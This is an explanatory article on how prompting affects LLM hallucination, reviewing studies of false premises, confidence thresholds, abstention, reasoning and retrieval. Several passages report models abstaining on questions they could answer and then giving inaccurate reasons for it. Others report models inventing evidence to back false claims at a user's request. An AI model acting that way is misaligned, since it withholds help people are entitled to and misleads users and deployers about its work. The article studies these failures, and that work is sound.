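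This makes the glossary's 77% hard to interpret, since asking again did almost as well on another task. A glossary is still a sensible precaution where abbreviations have several meanings. For example, "DX" stands for direct expansion in refrigeration, but a general-purpose model may not interpret it that way. The top result came from putting more data into the prompt, which is closer to retrieval than to rewording.

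The failure in the last row is more credible because it occurred even though the judge was apparently biased towards the new methods. The extraction step kept the main components of the project but dropped requirements such as monitoring, documentation and a security audit. The writing step did not receive the original prompt, so it couldn't restore them. When the researchers gave the writing step the original prompt as a checklist, the judge rated the new method higher in eight of ten runs. Ten runs are too few for a reliable percentage, but giving every step the full instructions is an easy fix.

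All 100 runs of each method used the same task, so they show how much the answers vary on that task but not whether the method works on others. GPT-5-chat is also several versions behind OpenAI's current models.

### Remedies that cause new errors

A prompt that corrects one kind of mistake can introduce another. In *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete sentences such as "Chickens do not lay eggs because". A correct reply rejects the false premise, but LLaMA 2 answered that chickens are mammals. On 150 false premises, LLaMA 2 replied correctly 47% of the time, Orca-2 40% and Vicuna 22%. The study appeared at a workshop in May 2025 and used open models that are now well out of date.

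The researchers then tried several remedies on LLaMA 2. They added a warning that the prompt could be misleading, gave examples of good replies, or instructed the model to rewrite its answer and correct any errors. All of these reduced hallucination on the false premises. The researchers also tested the same statements without the "not", which made the premises true. Without the remedies, LLaMA 2 had completed nearly all of these correctly. With them, some of its answers contradicted the true premises. It answered that ice is denser than water when given the warning, and that snakes are not reptiles when given the warning and examples.

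One likely reason is that the model could barely tell true premises from false ones. When Varshney and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 whether statements were accurate, it was right 62.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A warning made it object to premises more often, but it couldn't reliably tell which ones were false. The remedy that worked best overall included examples of both true and false statements, with and without negation, but it still caused some errors on true premises.

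Whether it is worth warning a model about false premises depends on how often users' questions contain them. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 questions do. A warning that fixes 40% of those removes 20 errors, but if it also introduces errors into 4% of the other 950 answers, it adds 38, a net increase of 18. A test containing only false-premise questions would miss the added errors and make the warning look like a success.

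The same instruction can also have opposite effects on different models. In *Null-Shot Prompting*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use the examples in an "Examples" section that didn't exist. Compared with the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a set of algebra problems rose by 34%, while Claude 3 Opus's score on a test of common sense fell by 99%. The effect also varied by task within a single model. Gemini 1.0 Pro's score rose by 38% on the algebra problems and fell by 64% on trivia questions.

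A lower score in that study does not necessarily mean more hallucination, because an accuracy test gives no credit for pointing out that the section is missing. Taveekitworachai and colleagues note that a model ought to do this, and some models did. These models are old too, but the result is a good reason to test a prompt that worked on somebody else's model before using it.

Ordinary requests can also increase fabrication. In Naboulsi's experiment with invented references, asking for at least two citations more than doubled the rate. Many business prompts contain similar demands, such as "always give a source" or "list five reasons". If the model has only three good reasons, it may make up the other two.

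### Step-by-step instructions for models that already reason

Developers now train many models to work through a problem before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. The models in the study by Anh-Hoang and colleagues predate this training, so their gains from step-by-step prompts may not carry over to these newer models. None of the experiments described here tested a current reasoning model on the same task with and without an instruction to think step by step.

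The closest evidence suggests that asking a model in general terms to reason more would add little. In the 60 DeepSeek-R1 runs that Rahmanian and colleagues annotated, the reasoning ranged from about 500 to 9,600 tokens, and its length had almost no correlation with the number of errors (−0.01). A model may write more when a task is harder, which could hide a benefit from extra reasoning. But Claude Fable 5.2 gained little from running at maximum reasoning effort, which also suggests that any benefit is small.

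The three Qwen3 models also had reasoning switched on, and they still benefited from rules about what to check. For models like these, writing such rules is probably more useful than adding the words "think step by step". If more reasoning seems necessary, the deployer can often increase it in the model's settings, which is more direct than asking for it in the prompt. "Think step by step" is still worth testing on a small model or one with reasoning switched off to save money.

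Written reasoning can also mislead its reader. Orca-2 was asked which of five cricketers were not in Australia's winning team at the 2007 World Cup. It went through the options methodically, ruled out Shane Warne because it said he had been in the team, and gave the other four as its answer. Warne was not in the team, as he had already retired from one-day internationals, and two of the other four, Shaun Tait and Brad Hogg, played in the tournament.

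Requiring quotations doesn't fully solve this. Rahmanian and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often repeated a phrase from the requirements and then gave a conclusion that the phrase did not support. For example, it quoted a statement that requirements and systems are created and used throughout a project, and concluded that they were components of the project. A reviewer who checks only that the quotation is genuine would miss the error.

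## What happens when the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is sure?

Besides using rules and worked examples to get more right answers, deployers can ask a model not to answer when it is unsure, with a line such as "don't hallucinate" or "say so if you don't know". The birthday prompt included such a line, "If you know", and DeepSeek-V3 still gave Kalai and colleagues three wrong dates.

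### Can "don't hallucinate" work?

In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explains why he no longer finds the instruction silly. For a model to follow it, something inside the model must differ between recalling a fact and improvising one, and training must connect the words "don't hallucinate" to that difference. Goldberg expected this training to be easy once the difference exists, and guessed that developers of strong commercial models had already done it.

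Goldberg's argument requires only that a model detect when it is improvising, much as a witness can know that she has forgotten a number plate without knowing the number. A reader replied under the post that a system that only manipulates text can't tell which of many possible worlds is the real one. That is a fair objection to expecting a model to verify its answers, but Goldberg's argument doesn't depend on verification.

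There is good evidence for the internal difference, including the "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a broader signal in ten small open models in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Before each model began its response, they measured how strongly it favoured starting an answer over starting an abstention. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, this measure was higher for the answerable question 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for chance.

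Even so, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether to answer, based on the activity of selected parts of the model. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning, so the models contained useful information that they did not fully use. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper, describes the same gap in models that reason before answering, which often show signs of recognising an unanswerable question while reasoning but answer it anyway.

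These questions either had no answer or came without a document needed to answer them. The question about Kalai's birthday has an answer, but the model never learned it, and that kind of gap may be harder for a model to detect.

Models seem to act on their confidence to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports 1,000 trials in which Google's open Gemma 27B could abstain but was given no confidence threshold. The model abstained more often when its confidence was low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. Telling a model to answer only if it is sure may therefore have some effect, but a deployer would rarely regard 39% as sure.

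### How sure is sure enough?

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

| Harm of a wrong answer, L | Confidence threshold, t |
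|---|---|
| 0 (nothing lost) | 0% |
| 1 (as bad as a right answer is good) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The formula uses the real probability of being right, but a model can only use its own estimate. Suppose a model estimates that it has an 80% chance of being right on each question in a set, but it gets only 60% of them right. At L = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the model answers. By its own estimate, it should average 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2 points per question. It has followed the instruction exactly, but it averages 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, which is worse for the deployer than the 0 it would have scored by abstaining.

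Abstaining can be worth more or less than zero to a deployer. If it is worth a points, the threshold becomes (L + a) / (1 + L). With L = 3, an abstention that sends the customer to a helpful member of staff might be worth half as much as a right answer, which raises the threshold to 87.5%. One that only annoys the customer might be worth −0.2, which lowers it to 70%.

### An experiment with stated penalties

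Kalai and colleagues tested whether models use such a rule when the prompt states it. In February 2026, they put the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, the models saw only the question. In the other, the prompt also included a threshold, an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being right was below it, and the credit for abstaining. That credit equaled the threshold, which gives the same incentives as the penalty L.

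They also ran each condition with and without their consistency check, which makes a model abstain when its two answers disagree. The scores below are for L = 1, where a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Question only | Rule stated | Check only | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
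| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model. GPT-5 gained 0.13, equivalent to turning 130 wrong answers per 1,000 questions into abstentions without losing any right ones. That is a substantial improvement from a sentence that takes almost no effort to add.

For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the rule did about as well as the check, which needs extra calls to the model. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check did clearly better. Adding the rule to the check gained only another 0.02 to 0.05, so the two methods probably removed many of the same errors.

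Kalai and colleagues report that at the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even when the prompt stated the rule. A deployer with those penalties would have done better with a program that always outputs "I don't know". At L = 3, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, but a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

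The size of the losses when the models saw only the question follows from the scores above and the models' accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, was right on 71% of the questions, so a score of 0.43 at L = 1 means that it was wrong on 28%. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the experiment's code, confirms that the researchers scored the same answers again at each penalty. The calculation gives these approximate scores:

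| Model, question only | L = 3, no check | L = 3, check | L = 9, no check | L = 9, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 | 0.3 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −3.5 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

At L = 9, the check alone would not have brought any of the models up to zero on these questions. This matters because deployers whose errors are expensive have the most reason to write "only answer if you are sure" in the prompt.

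SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be difficult for models, so a model should score better at every penalty in a product with easier questions. The questions are also short, each has one right answer, and the models could not search for it. The researchers used default settings and did not tune the prompts. Developers have since replaced all four models. The identity of one is uncertain, because *Reproducing the experiments* lists GPT-5.2 where the article gives GPT-5.

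The experiment also put the rule next to each question. It did not test the rule in a system prompt, where a deployer would normally put it, perhaps among dozens of other instructions.

### Does the model respond to the number or to the permission?

In all cases but one, the four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence, as in the example of the model that is 80% sure but right only 60% of the time. Permission to abstain may instead affect a model's answers much more than the stated number does. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

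Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate them. The main tests used twelve versions of open models with three to eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. Moon gave the models the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, then reworded it while keeping the threshold at 75%.

| Prompt | Average share of questions on which the models abstained |
|---|---|
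| No rule | 4% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule in two other wordings | 10% and 35% |
| Rule as a points penalty | 24% |
| Original rule with a request to be brief | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The models' knowledge was the same in every row, so nearly all of this variation comes from the wording. Changing the threshold had far less effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should increase abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. A deployer who adds "I abstain" to a prompt and sees far fewer errors could easily conclude that the model is applying the 90% threshold, when it would behave almost the same way at 50%.

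Moon also showed each model its own earlier answer, gave the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to submit it under the rule. The twelve models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Overconfidence can't fully explain this result, because the prompt supplied the probability. However, some models relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the probability given.

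Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on that test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained. The abstention rates of the study's eight additional models, which had up to 32 billion weights, changed by no more than 4.8 points.

Results for stronger models are mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 99% sure. The models still answered nearly all of the hardest questions, which came from an expert-level test called Humanity's Last Exam. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

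This seems to conflict with Kalai and colleagues' finding that abstention rose with the threshold. The wording is one possible reason, since Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold itself, while a model told only the penalty has to work out the threshold. But they found similar performance when they tried the penalty wording on a small scale. The harder questions and the different models may matter more. Both groups found that the models abstained far too rarely when the penalty for errors was high.

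### Can training make the instruction work?

Goldberg's argument depends on training, and a prompt may fail because the developer never trained the model to follow it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models largely ignored penalties stated in prompts. The researchers then trained models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Models trained with different penalties learned different levels of caution on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one model to take the penalty from its prompt, so even with training, it was hard to make a model adjust its caution when instructed.

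Moon had the same difficulty when fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in the training data, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. At 75%, it answered only 1%. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions it answered rose to between 93% and 94%.

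System prompts for chatbots often ask for short replies, so a deployer could undo this kind of training by accident. Training on four thresholds made the model's behaviour more orderly, but asking for brevity still made it go back to answering. These experiments used small models and one training recipe. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that a current model can guess very little when told to answer only if it is confident. But the test always includes that instruction, so it can't show how much of the restraint comes from the prompt and how much from training that would work without it.

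### Asking for a confidence figure

A deployer can ask the model to state how confident it is and have ordinary software, rather than the model, withhold answers below the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have scored on Humanity's Last Exam. The scores below are averages for penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for the size of the penalty. Always abstaining scores zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Score when the model decides | Score when software applies the threshold |
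|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 points | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 points | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 47 points | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 84 points | −0.85 | −0.17 |

Software improved every score because, unlike the models, it applied the threshold. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often detect their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The table only partly supports this conclusion, because confidence that differs from accuracy by 50 points is a poor guide to when an answer is right, and none of the ten models did better than always abstaining. GPT-5-nano reached a score of roughly zero, probably because its stated confidence was so low that the software withheld nearly all its answers.

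The exam is far harder than a typical customer's question, and the gap should be smaller on easier material. But a deployer shouldn't treat a stated 90% as a 90% chance of being right without checking. Moon had a similar result with a related signal, the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Using that probability directly, with a threshold of 75%, scored worse than always abstaining.

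Adjusting the signal to match the models' real accuracy helped. With a threshold of 50%, software using the adjusted signal answered 46% of the questions and was right on 71% of those. On the scale where a wrong answer loses one point, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the "I abstain" prompt. The adjustment required questions with known answers that resembled the ones the system would face. When Moon adjusted the signal on one collection of trivia and used it on another, the score at a threshold of 75% was lower than always abstaining would have earned.

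### Abstaining when the model could have answered

The "I abstain" prompt did badly in that comparison because it made the models too cautious. They answered only 7% of the questions. 82% of those answers were right, but the models withheld many others that would have been right. At a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got about 155 (32%) right.

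*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* describes a more controlled test, in which models could answer "Unknown" to questions with two possible answers. When the models had to answer the questions they had marked "Unknown" without that option, they were right about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The paper describes this as bias rather than inability, which is fair if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. But if a wrong answer does three times as much harm (L = 3), the threshold for answering is 75%, and a deployer would want the model to abstain on a typical question from this group. A model could also reach 66% accuracy by reliably answering about a third of the questions correctly and guessing on the rest with a 50% chance of being right.

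The models could not explain why they abstained. When the researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the question had no answer, the models gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases. Such explanations may mislead a deployer who wants to find out why a chatbot declines so often.

A model can abstain often even when the prompt sets a low confidence threshold. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the prompt required only a 10% chance of being right.

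The opposite instruction, to always give a best guess, raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct SimpleQA answers from 37% to 46% in an experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The model had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, so it could have answered roughly a quarter of those correctly. Since most of those guesses would have been wrong, abstaining is better unless errors are nearly harmless.

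GPT-5-mini gained even less from the same instruction, which raised its right answers from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, or about one more right answer for every ten more wrong ones. This result also shows that a prompt can remove caution very effectively. Some testers do this on purpose. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a prompt that calls the test a guessing game and adds, "There's no penalty for being wrong". A deployer who compares models by their scores on such a test learns how much they know when told to guess, but little about how they behave when told not to.

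A deployer can judge a cautious instruction as they would compare two models, by running the same questions with and without it and weighing the right answers lost against the wrong ones avoided. The consistency check does well by this measure, avoiding about 10 wrong answers for every 3 right ones lost on Claude Opus 4.5.

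## Why do some errors survive every prompt?

People who say that prompts can't control hallucination may mean any of these claims:

- A prompt does not fully determine whether a model hallucinates.
- No useful prompt brings the hallucination rate to zero.
- Prompting is pointless.

A prompt does not fully determine how often a model hallucinates, because the same prompt works better with some models than others. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) gave 15 model configurations without web search the same difficult opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and told them all to cite sources for their factual claims. The average hallucination rate ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano.

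Prompting can help. For example, stating the penalty for a wrong answer improved the scores of all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested. The remaining claim, that no useful prompt eliminates every error, needs a longer argument.

### The trade-off between errors and answers

A prompt that tells the model to always reply "I don't know" would eliminate hallucinations if the model obeyed, but nobody would use the product. The important measure is how many errors remain when the model still answers a reasonable share of the questions.

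*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, and the second to 8%. But the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest. The paper therefore compares error rates only between systems with the same coverage, meaning the share of questions a system answers.

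The table below shows the trade-off for an imaginary model that receives 1,000 questions. It correctly answers 99% of the 400 questions where its confidence is highest, 90% of the next 300, 60% of the next 200 and 10% of the last 100.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers with added documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 700 | 34 | 4.9% | 34 |
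| 900 | 114 | 12.7% | 54 |
| 1,000 | 204 | 20.4% | 64 |

A prompt that asks for more caution moves the model along this curve. If the model gives 700 answers instead of 1,000, it avoids 170 wrong answers but loses 130 right ones. Even when it gives only 400, four are wrong, because the model is sometimes wrong when it is very sure.

The last column assumes the deployer supplies documents that raise accuracy on the hardest 300 questions to 90%. This shifts the curve, so the model makes fewer errors while answering just as many questions. A better model can also shift the curve.

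Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the error rate can be written as

r = (w − g − (1 − c) × d) / c

Here r is the error rate among the answers given, c is coverage, and w is the share of all questions the original model would get wrong if it answered everything. The share of withheld questions it would have got wrong is d, and g is the net share of all questions on which a new method corrects its answer. In the table's second row, w is 0.204, c is 0.7, d is 170/300 and g is zero, so r is 4.9%. To reduce errors without answering fewer questions, a method has to withhold more wrong answers in place of right ones (raising d) or get more answers right (raising g). Withholding 300 answers at random would reduce the number of errors from 204 to about 143 but leave the error rate among the answers given at 20.4%.

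Prompting a model to withhold answers when its confidence is low can prevent more errors than withholding the same number at random. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Şenol used a series of prompts to have each model list what it needed to know, rate its confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating was at least 90%. Wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions, from 13.1% with a prompt to reason and then answer. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left 11.5%.

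The share of questions answered correctly also fell, from 87% to about 79%. The models lost about two right answers for every wrong one they avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. About one in ten of the answers they still gave was wrong.

*MuninAI* (2026) reports a much larger improvement from wrapping models in an agent system for research groups. With the system, the open model gpt-oss-20b answered 63% of the questions instead of 84%, but the error rate among its answers fell from 52% to 10%. It therefore answered about 56% of all questions correctly instead of 41%, and 7% incorrectly instead of 44%. Withholding answers could not by itself have increased the number of right answers.

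A prompt can shift the curve somewhat when it helps a model use information it already has. For example, the rules that Rahmanian and colleagues wrote for class diagrams improved the diagrams. A large shift usually takes new information or a better model.

### Why theory doesn't settle the question

Kalai and colleagues proved a minimum error rate that applies only to base models, so their proof can't show that an assistant will hallucinate no matter how it is prompted.

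*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) goes further, concluding from the theorems on inevitable hallucination that no technique relying only on the model itself, including step-by-step prompting, can eliminate hallucination. But those theorems assume exactly one correct output for every input, so replying "I don't know" to a question that has an answer counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) allows abstention and finds that, in some formal domains, a system may have to leave many questions unanswered to avoid hallucination. This result supports the idea of a trade-off between answering questions and avoiding hallucination, but it gives no error rates for real products, so the argument that no prompt prevents every error has to be based on experiments.

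### Facts the model lacks or can't recall

No fixed prompt can supply facts that are missing from both the model's weights and its input. It is hard to tell how many errors these missing facts cause, because a model can also fail to produce a fact it has learned.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two cases for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text leading up to a fact, such as the name of the club where Oasis played their first gig, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. They then asked ordinary questions without that text, both where the band first played and which band first played at that club.

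Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts reliably. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Prompt Sensitivity, Anh-Hoang and colleagues' measure of how much the wording matters, would therefore probably be low here.

Reasoning helped more. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore a partial exception to the rule that shifting the curve takes new information or a better model. Even with reasoning, the leading models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

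Reasoning seems to help partly because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions was 26.2%, up from 20.6% without reasoning. Real reasoning helped more, partly because it brought up related facts that led to the answer. But when one of those facts was false, the final answer was also more likely to be false.

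Adding "think step-by-step" to a prompt for a model that already reasons achieves much less than switching reasoning on. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports recall gains of 1.1% and 1.3% for gpt-oss-20b on two sets of factual questions, but the same words lowered three models' accuracy in mathematics.

Wikipedia is a favourable case, since developers are likely to train on it. A company's current tariffs are more likely to be missing from the training data. They may also be half-familiar, which is where models seem most inclined to guess. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. A deployer that tests its chatbot by asking about an invented product may therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

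### False premises in users' questions

A user's input can contain a false premise, as in a test question that asks what year Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. The deployer can tell the model to look out for false premises, but Varshney and colleagues found that this made LLaMA 2 reject some true ones too.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same problem in the much newer Gemini 3 Flash. They used software to rewrite the system prompt repeatedly and keep the versions that scored best. These are the results for questions about cancer, without any documents:

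| System prompt | False premises fully corrected | Sound questions treated as sound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29% | 100% |
| Tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% |
| Tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |

The prompt tuned only on false premises does very well on questions that contain them but badly on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13% of the questions. At that rate, the plain prompt would handle about 908 of 1,000 questions properly, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question about 900, and the prompt tuned only on false premises about 309.

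For a cancer charity, the prompt tuned on both kinds of questions might still be the best choice. Compared with the plain prompt, it would correct about 27 more false premises but wrongly challenge about 35 more sound questions. That is worthwhile if an uncorrected premise does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an unnecessary challenge. For sound questions, the judge checked only how the model treated the premise, so some answers counted as successes may have been false for other reasons.

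No wording did well on both kinds of question because the model was poor at recognising true premises. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check the premises one at a time, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. A prompt can make such a model more or less suspicious, but can't by itself supply the medical knowledge needed to tell true premises from false ones.

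Users also differ in how strongly their requests assume a claim is true. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five levels, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims on average, and 37–70% at the most insistent level. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2–11%. The models were from 2025, and the experiment did not test whether a system prompt could make them challenge false claims more often.

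A user's wording can even override information that the model has. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test of three small open models that read images. The researchers kept only images whose objects the models had counted correctly, then asked the models to describe more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies when there were three. When an image contained more than four objects, the models described the false number in up to 80–90% of cases, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

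Switching off a few components inside the models cut the average share of such errors from 43–64% to 1–10%. An organisation that runs an open model could try this, but a deployer that rents access to a model can't.

### Long inputs and long conversations

The system prompt stays the same throughout a conversation, while the rest of the input grows to include the model's own mistakes. In Fan and colleagues' three-turn conversations, hallucination rates rose with each turn in law, research and medicine. They fell in programming, probably because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones such as fixing a single function.

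Some mistakes persisted word for word. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first replies and repeated 34 of them (20%) later in the same conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). An early error can also cause later ones without being repeated. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes more than 70–90% of the errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier responses.

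*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it planted errors in the conversation history. Errors relevant to the final question did the most damage. Merging the whole history into one long prompt increased hallucination.

Long inputs can be a problem even without a conversation. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 74% of true premises with no documents and 66% when it received every passage they had collected for the question. Irrelevant material, rather than length, may have caused this drop. Either way, rewording the standing instructions would leave the material in place, so the deployer would have to change what goes into the input, for instance by selecting fewer passages or starting a new conversation when the customer changes the subject.

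### Random sampling

Sampling produced three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and it also affects questions that a model can sometimes answer. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question and found that the share of questions with at least one right answer kept rising as they sampled more.

Models still make errors when the temperature is lowered to remove randomness from their answers. Fan and colleagues measured an average hallucination rate of 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 at the lowest temperature and 59.6% at a temperature of 1. Temperature influences which answer a particular customer gets, but it hardly changed the average rate.

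Sampling also makes it easy to overestimate a prompt. Suppose a model answers a question about refunds correctly 90% of the time. A tester who asks it three times has a 73% chance of seeing three right answers and may conclude that the prompt has fixed the problem. If 1,000 customers then ask the same question, about 100 will get a false answer.

### Model updates

The same prompt can give different results when a developer changes the model. Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 without reasoning, using the same opening questions and instructions, and found that the average hallucination rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. The rate fell by 20 percentage points on medical guidelines and by six on legal cases.

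An update can also make things worse, as the move from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 did in Artificial Analysis' test. The models in these comparisons have different names, so a deployer would at least know that something had changed. When a developer replaces the model behind an unchanged name, as OpenAI does with "chat-latest", a deployer that doesn't follow the release notes may first learn of the change from its customers.

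### Will better instruction-following solve this?

A developer could argue that many of these failures come from models that follow instructions poorly, and that newer models follow them well. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience supports this, falling from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Google may have trained the newer model to abstain without being told to, but a deployer that writes "answer only if you are sure" can now choose a model that mostly answers only when it is sure.

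When the model lacks a fact, however, obeying that instruction produces an abstention, and the customer still needs an answer from somewhere else.

Training a model to follow instructions better could also make some errors worse, because the model follows users' instructions too. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two open models had supported false claims. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always because the user had asked for an article or report backing the claim. A system prompt can tell the model to put accuracy before such requests, but the deployer has to test whether the model still does so when a customer insists.

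## What do retrieval and tools fix, and what errors do they leave?

Suppose a customer asks a home insurer's chatbot, "Does my policy cover a burst pipe? I had been away for 40 days when it happened." The insurer's current policy stops covering water damage once a home has been empty for 30 days, unless the owner turned the water off. The previous edition allowed 60 days. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can put the current rule in the model's input.

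### From the document to the answer

Retrieval starts with indexing, before any customer asks a question. Software splits the insurer's documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Indexing can introduce errors. If the current wording exists only as a scanned image that the software can't read, the index will contain only the old edition. The software may also split the text after "30 days" and put the exception for people who turned their water off in a separate passage.

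When the question arrives, the software turns it into a list of numbers too and searches for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a passage. The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are about similar things, but the passage may not contain the answer. Insurers often call a burst pipe an "escape of water", so for a question about a burst pipe, a weak embedding model might rank a page about boiler repairs above the right clause.

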